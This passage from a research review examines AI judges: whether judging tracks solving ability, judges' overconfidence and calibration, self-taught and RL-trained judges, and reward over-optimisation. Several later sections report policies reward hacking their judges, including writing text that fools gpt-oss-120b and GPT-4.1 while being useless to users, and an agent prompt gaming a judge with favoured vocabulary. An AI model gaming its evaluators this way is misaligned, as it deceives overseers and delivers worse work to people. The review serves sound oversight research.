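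The researchers then measured how closely solving and judging go together once the correctness of the answer is held fixed. Let G be 1 if the judge solves the question, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it judges is right. The partial correlation is

r(G,J | A) = (r_GJ − r_GA·r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)),

where r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability.

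That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a judge has solved half of the questions, and 60 per cent of the answers it checks are right, whether or not it solved the question. It accepts 95 per cent of the right answers in both halves, but it rejects 60 per cent of the wrong answers to questions it solved and only 30 per cent of the wrong answers to the rest. Solving the question doubles its chance of catching a mistake, yet the partial correlation is only about 0.17. A weak correlation is therefore compatible with a large effect on false positives. *AdvancedMathBench* found a similar pattern in proof-checking, where models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones.

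Lin and colleagues also tried showing each judge its own answer as a reference, which raised the correlation between solving and judging by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, models that answered more than half the questions correctly became better judges, and the others became worse. The method brings judges closer to a solve-rate ceiling by design, because a judge that relies on its own wrong answer will reject a correct one and accept any answer that contains the same mistake.

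*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) used a different design that avoids the problem with F1. The researchers took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult user requests and had another model insert a fault into each. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair the answers, once unaided and once with feedback explaining the fault. The researchers selected the cases where Qwen's repair worked only with feedback, which gave them pairs with a known winner.

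Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs without seeing the feedback. It picked the working repair 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2 per cent when it had needed the feedback. The difference suggests that being unable to solve a problem makes it harder to judge. But the faults Gemini couldn't fix unaided may also have been harder to spot for other reasons. The lower figure comes from at most 205 pairs, so chance alone could move it by six points or more.

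Under a strict solve-rate ceiling, accuracy in the second group would be close to guessing, but 72 per cent is well above that. Accuracy was much lower when Gemini 3 Flash had written both repairs. On the pairs where only its feedback-assisted repair worked, it preferred the working version just 54.4 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, did so 54.6 per cent of the time. These figures are not quite comparable with a coin toss, because judges could also call a tie, which counts as a failure here. A stronger judge was much more accurate on Qwen's repairs, where Qwen itself was right on 67.6 per cent of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 80.8 per cent.

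Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain this by the gap in ability between the models. Problems that Qwen fails to solve are still fairly easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those that Gemini 3 Flash fails to solve are hard for both Gemini models. A stronger model's failed repairs may also be more convincing, which would fit Song and colleagues' finding that a fixed verifier helps less as the generator improves. The figures for models judging their own repairs are probably the most relevant to a self-taught judge, because such a judge usually has to evaluate answers from a model much like itself.

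### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort N verdicts into groups by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of verdicts in group m, acc_m is the share of them that are right and conf_m is their average confidence. If a judge reports 95 per cent confidence on 600 verdicts and gets 80 per cent of them right, and reports 60 per cent on another 400 and gets 60 per cent right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the overall accuracy. It can be zero even when the calibration error is large, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

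In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models, none newer than mid-2025, to choose between the paired answers in JudgeBench and state how sure they were. The most accurate, Qwen3-235B, was right 77 per cent of the time, with a calibration error of 12 points. GPT-4o was right 50 per cent of the time, with an error of 39 points, and GPT-4.1-nano 27 per cent of the time, with an error of 57. Less accurate judges were generally more overconfident, but judges with similar accuracy could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were right 64 and 66 per cent of the time, with calibration errors of 18 and 27 points respectively.

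An accuracy of 27 per cent looks odd for a choice between two answers, where guessing should score about 50 per cent. A likely explanation is that the benchmark presents each pair twice, with the order reversed. If a judge has to be right both times, guessing scores only 25 per cent. The study would then somewhat overstate overconfidence, because a judge that guessed and reported 50 per cent confidence would appear 25 points overconfident. This can't explain all of GPT-4o's error, since models like it mostly reported confidence between 90 and 100 per cent.

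Tian and colleagues also sampled ten verdicts for each pair and measured confidence as the share of votes for the winning verdict. GPT-4o's calibration error rose to 47 points, and was 45 when they instead used the probabilities the model gave to the two verdicts. A lopsided vote among the Self-Taught Evaluator's 32 test-time judgments might therefore be weak evidence that its verdict is right.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) varied task difficulty directly in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Their study mostly measures models' confidence in their own answers, so it bears on judging only indirectly. Across all the tests, eleven models reported 88 per cent confidence on average and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions but underconfident on easier science and reading tests.

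Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one in which little besides difficulty changes. They give a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year margin, the models reported 34 per cent confidence when the actual probability was about 10 per cent. For the 20-year margin, they reported 81 per cent when it was 92 per cent.

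The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not by enough. Michael and colleagues call this a hard-easy effect, which psychologists had already found in people. The effect follows almost automatically when confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with a correlation of 0.94 between their confidence and the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Better calibration on hard tasks therefore seems possible, at least when the model can detect what makes the question hard. It can easily detect a wider margin for error, but it may not detect a gap in its own knowledge.

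One part of the study measured judging by having the models rate their confidence in 2,000 supplied answers, about half of them deliberately false. Their average confidence that an answer was right was higher than the share of answers that were right, which resembles the tendency to accept too much that Lin and colleagues found.

Asking a different question may get more useful estimates from the same model. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) also studied models' assessments of their own answers. After each answer, twelve models rated their confidence, their ability, the effort the task required and other qualities. On hard tasks, confidence stayed badly calibrated even in large models. Effort ratings, with high effort treated as a sign of likely failure, were less optimistic and usually better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their advantage was greatest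 on reasoning tasks. For recalling facts, ability and confidence ratings were often more informative.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also let models decline hard questions after considering ratings of their confidence or effort. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28 per cent right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it was correct on 35 per cent of the questions it answered if it first reflected on its confidence, and 39 per cent if it first reflected on effort. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4 to 53.0 per cent. Its ratings helped predict which answers would be wrong, but it rarely declined. A judge that passes difficult cases to people needs both a signal that it may be wrong and a rule for using that signal to decide which cases to pass on. The study did not test whether effort ratings would work when a model judges someone else's answer.

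### How a plateau can hide overconfidence

Suppose 80 per cent of a benchmark's items are easy and 20 per cent are hard. A judge gets 95 per cent of the easy items right and 55 per cent of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87 per cent. If it reports 90 per cent confidence on every item, it is 3 points overconfident on average, but 5 points underconfident on the easy items and 35 points overconfident on the hard ones.

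Expected calibration error doesn't reveal the problem either. Every verdict has the same stated confidence, so they all fall into one group and the error is 3 points. Grouping them by difficulty would give an average error of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 35 = 11 points. In 1,000 verdicts, the judge makes 40 mistakes on easy items and 90 on hard ones, and its stated confidence doesn't help find them.

If further training raises accuracy on the easy items from 95 to 97 per cent and changes nothing on the hard ones, the overall score rises by less than two points. A developer might conclude that the judge is approaching the limit of what the benchmark can measure. Meanwhile, the supervised system may be moving on to harder work. If half of its tasks are hard, the original judge's accuracy falls to 75 per cent, 15 points below its constant 90 per cent confidence.

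Shen and colleagues warn that an evaluation can become biased or unstable when the judge performs better on some parts of the test than on others. Reporting accuracy and confidence separately for easy and hard items would expose the problem, but on new tasks developers may be unable to tell which items are hard for the judge.

### Whether a correction carries over to other tasks

An overconfident judge may still be useful if developers can correct its confidence afterwards. A common correction, temperature scaling, converts a reported probability s into σ(logit(s)/T), where logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)), σ is the inverse of logit, and T is a number chosen using labelled examples. With T = 2, a reported 95 per cent becomes 81 per cent. The correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help the judge distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It also can't move a probability from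 above one half to below it, which would be necessary on tasks where the judge is confident and usually wrong.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether such corrections carry over between domains. Their judges, mostly small open models, rated answers in eight domains, including mathematics, coding, summarisation and factual questions. The researchers fitted a correction in one domain and applied it in another, for every ordered pair of domains. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

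For the eight main judges, temperature scaling fitted in another area lowered the average Brier score by 0.147 but made it worse in 13 per cent of cases. Platt scaling, a more flexible correction that can also shift confidence scores up or down, lowered it by only 0.052 and made it worse in 34 per cent. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new area worked better, lowering the Brier score by 0.171 and making it worse in 9 per cent of cases. Labels from the new area also worked better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading commercial model tested. Sixteen of them improved its calibration, whereas Platt scaling fitted in another area made it worse on average.

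The difference in accuracy between the two areas did not reliably predict when a correction would fail. In the main experiment, its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. When a different model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09. Each area had only 40 items, so individual results are noisy, and the experiment varied subject matter more than difficulty. Still, a developer who calibrates a judge on easy tasks can't assume that the correction will work on hard ones.

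Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction can guarantee calibration in a new area without either labels from that area or some assumption about how it resembles the old one. For example, a judge could be given the same material and report the same confidence in two possible areas, even though a quarter of the answers are right in one and three-quarters are right in the other. Without labels, a correction has to give the same confidence in both, so it will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them.

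This is a serious problem for scalable oversight, where experts may be unable to supply even sixteen reliable labels for the hardest tasks. Developers would then have to assume that confidence relates to accuracy on those tasks as it does on easier ones, and the hard-easy effect gives some reason to doubt that.

### What the self-taught filter lets through

Wang and colleagues' recipe may add to the problem, because it keeps a training pair if at least one of 15 sampled judgments matches the constructed ranking. If each judgment matches with probability q, the chance of keeping the pair is 1 − (1 − q)^15.

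| Chance that one judgment matches | Chance that the pair stays in training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.997% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

A judge that guesses at random on a pair will therefore almost always supply a "correct" judgment for it. A judge that matches the ranking only one time in 20 will still supply one for about 54 per cent of such pairs. The filter checks only the verdict, so an explanation that reached the right verdict by luck can enter the training data. Because the recipe keeps only one judgment per pair, the training data don't distinguish a pair that the judge got right once from a pair that it got right 15 times.

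The constructed ranking may also be wrong. Suppose the designated loser is really the better answer, and the judge correctly prefers it 95 per cent of the time. The recipe treats those judgments as failures. In about 54 per cent of such cases, it will find a judgment that prefers the worse answer and train the model to imitate it. A label may be especially likely to be wrong when the judge almost always disagrees with it, but the filter still keeps about half of the pairs with that much disagreement.

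These figures are calculated from the published recipe, not measured on the trained judge. They don't show how many pairs the judge was guessing on, or how much harm lucky reasoning does. The judge's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose by almost 13 points despite the filter. But its calibration could still have worsened on the hard pairs, where lucky judgments would be most common.

A stricter filter would keep out most of the guesses. If developers required at least 12 matching judgments out of 15, a guessing judge would meet that threshold on fewer than 2 per cent of pairs, and a judge that was right 95 per cent of the time would meet it on more than 99 per cent. But a judge that was right 80 per cent of the time would miss it on about a third of pairs. Those pairs are probably useful for training, since the judge has some ability on them but still makes mistakes. Developers could also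 use the excluded pairs to teach the judge when to express doubt.

### Poor elicitation and wrong labels

A judge's score on hard tasks may stop improving before the judge reaches its competence ceiling. The prompt or scoring method may fail to bring out what the model can do, or the benchmark may mark some correct verdicts as mistakes.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a judge scoring answers out of ten assigns a probability to every possible score, but the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 9, and another a 60 per cent chance of an 8 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5. Both receive an 8, although their average scores are 8.4 and 6.8. Using all the probabilities could be valuable, because the candidates often include a good answer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks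 for agents, a perfect verifier choosing among all the leaderboard's attempts would succeed on 98.9 per cent of the tasks.

The experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also gives some evidence that elicitation matters. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each original answer directly with its faulty version, it preferred the original 96 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of fault. Even if all its errors were on the 205 faults that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't repair unaided, it would have chosen correctly on more than three-quarters of them. Yet when it compared two attempted repairs in those cases, it chose correctly only 54.6 per cent of the time. The direct comparison is easier, because the two versions differ in little except the fault. But the judge evidently had much of the relevant knowledge and failed to use it when the answers also differed in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues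 found signs that it gave too much weight to changes in style.

Light training can also bring out abilities that a prompt alone does not. The review reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B produced a 14 per cent gain on JudgeBench. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026, *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*) asked a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. With only a few examples in the prompt, the model did much better than chance. Training on 160 examples improved its predictions further. On Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult requests, agreement with GPT-5.4's scores rose from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. A comparison method that used about 31 times as many examples reached 0.55.

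Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and only needed training to elicit it. However, the target was GPT-5.4's score. If GPT-5.4 overrates an answer, the trained model learns to predict the inflated score, and that prediction counts as a success. The result supports the idea that self-training can bring out latent ability, but it doesn't show that the model could recognise mistakes that GPT-5.4 misses.

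Wrong labels can explain why a judge's accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, but they alone are unlikely to explain scores near chance on a carefully checked benchmark. If a benchmark mislabels 10 per cent of its pairs, a perfect judge will score 90 per cent and appear to have stopped improving. If that judge is always certain, it will also appear 10 points overconfident. But for a judge that is really right 90 per cent of the time on hard pairs to score only 55 per cent, the benchmark would have to mislabel about 44 per cent of those pairs at random.

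Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated their experiment with less controlled data, using feedback from real conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the supposedly correct repair in only 34 per cent of the cases from Gemini 3 Flash. That could reflect bad labels as much as bad judging, because the labels for which repairs had worked also came from a model, and human annotators' agreement with them was low. Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the deliberately inserted faults. The labelling model had received an explanation of how to fix each inserted fault, and the high agreement there suggests that a model with a good reference can check work it would struggle to judge alone.

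An experiment could separate these explanations with problems that the judge's model repeatedly fails to solve but that experts can settle. Experts would relabel a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, since rechecking only the labels the judge disagreed with would tend to favour the judge. If its accuracy rose substantially under the new labels, errors in the old labels had lowered its score. The researchers would then keep the corrected labels and try to elicit better judgments by presenting the answers in both orders, allowing longer reasoning, using the full distribution of scores, and lightly fine-tuning the judge on a few hundred other problems. A large gain on problems outside the fine-tuning set would mean that the judge had ability that the original test missed.

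If accuracy stayed low through all of this, a real ceiling would become more likely, although researchers might still find a better prompt. Giving the judge a correct reference answer would then help identify the cause. A judge that improved sharply with the reference probably lacked the knowledge to find the answer, while one that still failed probably couldn't compare the answers properly. Researchers could also use the same problems to test the latent-ability ceiling, by comparing a self-taught judge with the best result that light tuning gets from its seed model. They would need to record the judge's confidence at every stage, because a judge can become more accurate on problems it can't solve and still be just as sure of its wrong verdicts.

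## Training on AI-generated rewards instead of human labels

Over five rounds of self-training, the judge built by Wang and colleagues improved unevenly across RewardBench's four categories of answer pairs. Its accuracy rose by 25 points on Chat Hard, which consists of the trickier conversational requests, but by only 2.5 points on Reasoning.

### Which kinds of judging improved

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model as a judge on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. The last row of the table shows a classifier that Nvidia trained on the same annotations. It outputs a score without writing any reasoning. All figures are percentages.

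| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-taught, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Self-taught, round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Self-taught, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
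| Classifier on human labels | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

The small gain on Reasoning is surprising, because every training instruction came from WildChat's reasoning category. The likely cause is that the responses labeled as worse answer slightly different questions, so the judge learns mainly to check whether an answer fits the request. That helps on Chat Hard but does little to help the judge find a mistake in a calculation. The version trained on GSM8K arithmetic problems, with their answer key, showed the opposite pattern. After one round it scored 83.0 on Reasoning, the highest of the four data sources Wang and colleagues compared, but it did not improve on Chat Hard.

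The Reasoning scores peaked in round three and then fell, but the same seed model reached 87.8 with human labels, so it could learn to judge reasoning better than self-training taught it to. Bowman and colleagues count a model as already having any ability that light training can bring out, so by their definition the self-taught judge stopped short of its latent ability. The apparent ceiling came from the synthetic pairs rather than the model. The results don't show whether there is a solve-rate ceiling, because Wang and colleagues didn't separate the problems that Llama could solve from the ones it couldn't.

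Most of the improvement also came early. The first round, when Mixtral supplied the judgments, added 8.5 of the 12.9 points, and the next four, when Llama learned from its own judgments, added the other 4.4.

On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with people rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent after five rounds. GPT-4 scored 79.1. People often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so these judges may already have been close to the highest agreement possible. Accuracy rose more on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, which people also rated, from 65.5 to 71.0 per cent. These results come from 2024 work on a Llama 3 model, so they can't show where a much stronger model would stop improving.

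### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers had already tried self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers and learn from the ones they prefer, and meta-rewarding models, which also grade their own judgments. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the altered-instruction pairs from the Self-Taught Evaluator and replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The judge earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the known ranking and 0 if not, so training favours whatever reasoning tends to end in correct verdicts.

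The training set contained 17,000 pairs built by altering instructions and 5,000 pairs of answers to competition maths problems, in which the rejected answer didn't match the known solution. The table gives accuracy before and after training for the larger of the two models, which was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The last five rows come from PPE, a benchmark that tests judges on checkable tasks and on people's votes between chatbots.

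| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, competition maths | 73.1 | 86.0 |
| PPE, broad knowledge | 72.1 | 79.0 |
| PPE, coding | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| PPE, graduate-level science | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| PPE, human preference | 65.9 | 66.3 |

(These JudgeBench figures count only verdicts that are right in both orders, so 48.6 is well above chance. The RewardBench figure is a little flattering, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.)

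Judging improved most on competition maths, where the training pairs came with an answer key. It rose by almost 13 points, roughly double the gain on the other checkable subjects. Some of J1's improvement therefore probably came from checkable answers, but Whitehouse and colleagues didn't train a version without the maths pairs, so nobody can say how much. Judging of coding answers improved by more than six points, even though the training data had no answer key for coding. This suggests that some of the skill carries over between subjects, whether it came from the maths pairs or the altered instructions.

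The training method mattered too. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, scored 81.7 on the maths test and 56.6 on JudgeBench. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model with no special training as a judge, scored 68.9 on JudgeBench, higher than J1. General reasoning ability seems to have helped at least as much as training in how to judge.

Agreement with human preferences again changed little. It rose from 56.4 to 60.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, but the 70-billion version, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all scored between 65 and 68. Because such different models scored so similarly, noise in the votes seems a better explanation than a limit specific to self-taught judges.

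Some 2026 work has moved away from self-teaching. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. An 8-billion-parameter judge that first copied gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning reached an agreement of 89 with it, where 100 is perfect. A version that learned only from the scores reached 86. Models rewarded by off-the-shelf Qwen3 judges improved only slightly.

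### When improvement levels off

A judge's benchmark score matters less than what happens when its verdicts are used as rewards. The model trained on these rewards, usually called the policy, may improve up to the quality the judge can recognise and then level off. It may instead learn to produce outputs the judge wrongly accepts, and get worse while its rewards go up. Or it may keep improving because it rarely makes the mistakes the judge misses. Experiments have produced all three outcomes, sometimes in the same study.

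In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. An AI judge marked each item as met or not met, and the weighted share of items met was the reward. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies marked the Qwen model's answers against the same rubrics, but these marks did not affect the training.

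With the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply throughout, while the panel's score rose much less and then flattened out. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training reward did not show.

To find out where the extra reward came from, Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric items that the policy had just started to get credit for and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. In the medical runs with the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, and in science from 63 to 75 per cent, so most of the new credit the policy earned late in training was undeserved.

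Testing the judge before training would have made its errors look much less serious. On the untrained policy's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel about 17 per cent of the time and wrongly gave credit in about 10 per cent of its verdicts. These figures count every rubric item, while the later one counts only new credits, so they aren't directly comparable. But the rise during training is real, as one would expect if the policy runs out of legitimate ways to raise its score while it can still exploit the judge's mistakes.

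The judge made ordinary mistakes, such as giving credit for one thing when an item asked for two, accepting a claim that the answer only hinted at, or accepting a related idea in place of the right one. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge of this type seems to have fewer of the same weaknesses, so adding a second judge to check the first may catch fewer errors than hoped.

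### When training finds the judge's mistakes

Reward over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 with an experimental design that others have since reused. They treated one model's scores as the true quality, trained a smaller reward model on its labels, and trained a policy against the smaller model. They then used the original model to score the policy's outputs.

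Liu and colleagues used this design, with gpt-oss-120b's scores as the ground truth. Their simplest judges gave a score from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. Most policies trained against them eventually earned close to 9 every time, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Neither penalising the policy for drifting too far from its starting point nor giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b prevented the collapse, although the rubrics made the judge more accurate.

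Judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning only appeared to solve the problem. The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose throughout training, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the best-scoring policy had learned to write text that misled judges and was of no use to the person asking. Its answers misled gpt-oss-120b even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against this. They also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 rated this 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

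This undermines a common check for over-optimisation, which is to use a better AI judge. If the better judge shares the weakness, the policy will appear to be improving. The same problem raises some doubt about the panel Mahmoud and colleagues relied on, though fooling three models from different companies at once should be harder than fooling one.

Accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict which judges would fail. The 4-billion-parameter judge that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning had an agreement of 85.9 with it, and the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned only from scores had 86.0. Yet policies trained against the smaller judge kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's ratings, while policies trained against the larger one over-optimised in the usual way. The kind of errors the judges made must have mattered more than how often they made them, as one would expect if systematic errors cause over-optimisation.

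A model can exploit a judge without any change to its weights. The field report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that reviewed contracts and code. One AI rewrote the agents' prompts, another judged the results, and the system kept the prompts that scored best. On one set of compliance cases, the judge's score for the agent's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent got no better at finding problems in the documents. The score rose because the rewritten prompt told the agent to wrap each explanation in vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

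Wahi tried to improve a judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge rated 54 code directories, and its exact agreement with the reference ratings started at 46.3 per cent. People had supplied the reference ratings for only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings supplied the rest. After four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules, agreement was 42.6 per cent. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9 per cent, with the scoring rules unchanged. This is one engineer's account of small test sets, but it suggests that a judge may stop improving under one kind of change and still respond to another.

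One gain in the report did carry over to new cases. On the largest set, 100 contract cases, prompt changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points, or two more passes, on the 19 held out. But an AI judge marked both groups here too, so the result doesn't show whether its marks were correct.

### When the judge's mistakes do little harm

With the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy kept improving until the end of training, both on the panel's scores and on HealthBench. The judge still made mistakes. In the medical runs, the whole panel rejected 15 to 21 per cent of the credit that the policy newly earned, but this share didn't grow during training. Presumably the policy could still earn more by writing better answers than by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

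Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* why many of a judge's errors never affect training. Some of the small judges they studied, which compare a maths answer with a reference solution, would accept certain meaningless answers on more than 60 per cent of problems. But a policy can learn to give such an answer only if it sometimes produces one by chance, and the original policy did so in 19 of about 175,000 answers. In three control runs against the most easily fooled judge, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

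They therefore measure what they call exposure, which for each type of bad answer is

N × (how often the policy produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it),

where N is the number of answers per training step, 256 in their experiments. If a policy produces some bad answer once in 10,000 attempts and the judge accepts it 60 per cent of the time, the exposure is about 0.015, or one undeserved reward every 65 steps. In the main experiments, the policy never took up a type of bad answer with an exposure below 1.9.

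To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned the policy to produce meaningless answers occasionally. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and in all 12 the type with the highest exposure was the first to take over. The judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether it would be exploited. One judge with 98 per cent accuracy failed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the 93 per cent accurate model it was built from failed in only one.

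None of the 12 runs on easy problems went wrong, even when exposure was high. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a reward counts for more when it is rare. When a share q of a group of eight answers earns a reward, each rewarded answer gets a boost of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The boost is 0.54 if six of the eight are rewarded and 2.47 if only one is. On a problem that the policy can hardly ever solve, a bad answer that the judge wrongly rewards may be the only one rewarded in its group, and it then gets the 2.47 boost.

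This makes a solve-rate ceiling more dangerous than the judge's average accuracy would suggest. The judge would accept the most wrong answers on the hardest problems, where each wrong acceptance also has the largest effect on training. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this combination, because they used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and judges that had reference solutions. A more capable policy would also try a wider range of answers and could find weaknesses in the judge that a small model would never reach.

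Even a judge that applies its rubric well can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of questions when it had the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and hardly any to penalising errors or padding.

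Whether the judge's mistakes were harmless depends on what one measures. The policy did improve on the rubrics' criteria, and training with the stronger judge roughly halved the decline in overall quality. But a more accurate judge can't make up for criteria missing from a rubric. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

### How human labels compare

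Human labellers have a ceiling too. They get tired, miss errors in unfamiliar subjects, and disagree with each other. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, each model's agreement with the experts was in the range other studies report between experts. The self-taught judge scored 88.3 on RewardBench, while the same model trained as a judge on human HelpSteer2 labels scored 85.6.

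That comparison favours the self-taught judge because it sets five rounds of self-training against one round on human labels. With repeated rounds, the human-label judge reached 87.0, which narrowed the gap to 1.3 points, a small difference for a test of about 3,000 pairs. By its last round, the self-taught judge was seven points ahead on Chat Hard, but the human-label judge was about four points ahead on Reasoning, the category that is probably closest to checking an AI system's work.

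Combining the two kinds of data made little difference. In a single round of training, synthetic pairs alone scored 83.5, human labels alone 85.6, and the best mixtures 85.8. Starting self-training from a model already trained on human labels didn't clearly help either. Adding human labels at random to a large pool of synthetic ones doesn't seem to help much, at least on this benchmark.

The result supports using cheap AI labels where they are about as good as human ones. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that neither people nor the judge can check. RewardBench can compare the two kinds of label only because someone already knows which answer in each pair is better. Nobody could build such a benchmark for a task where the better answer is unknown, and a judge that agreed perfectly with people on that task might only be repeating their mistakes.

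On such tasks, the better labels are the ones with less harmful errors. Suppose each person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI judge 65 per cent. If people make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five will be right 68 per cent of the time, slightly better than the judge, which may gain almost nothing from repeated votes. But voting loses its advantage if the same persuasive wrong answer fools everybody, which is quite likely when a task is beyond all of them. Neither the HelpSteer2 comparison nor the expert agreement figures measure how often that happens.

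Human labellers have an advantage over AI judges even when they are no more accurate, because they are too slow and expensive to score millions of a policy's outputs. An AI judge can score that many, which lets the policy learn exactly what the judge accepts. The same can happen with a reward model trained on human labels, so most of this advantage disappears in ordinary RLHF.

### What a developer could change

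Developers should probably use a program to check results wherever one can. Writing tests or collecting answer keys takes effort, but checking a number takes almost no computing power. AI judges are cheaper than human labelers, but they can need a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues needed 32 graphics processors to run a reasoning judge, as many as they used to train the policy, and a full run took about 120 hours. Judges that compare answers in pairs made training about six times slower still.

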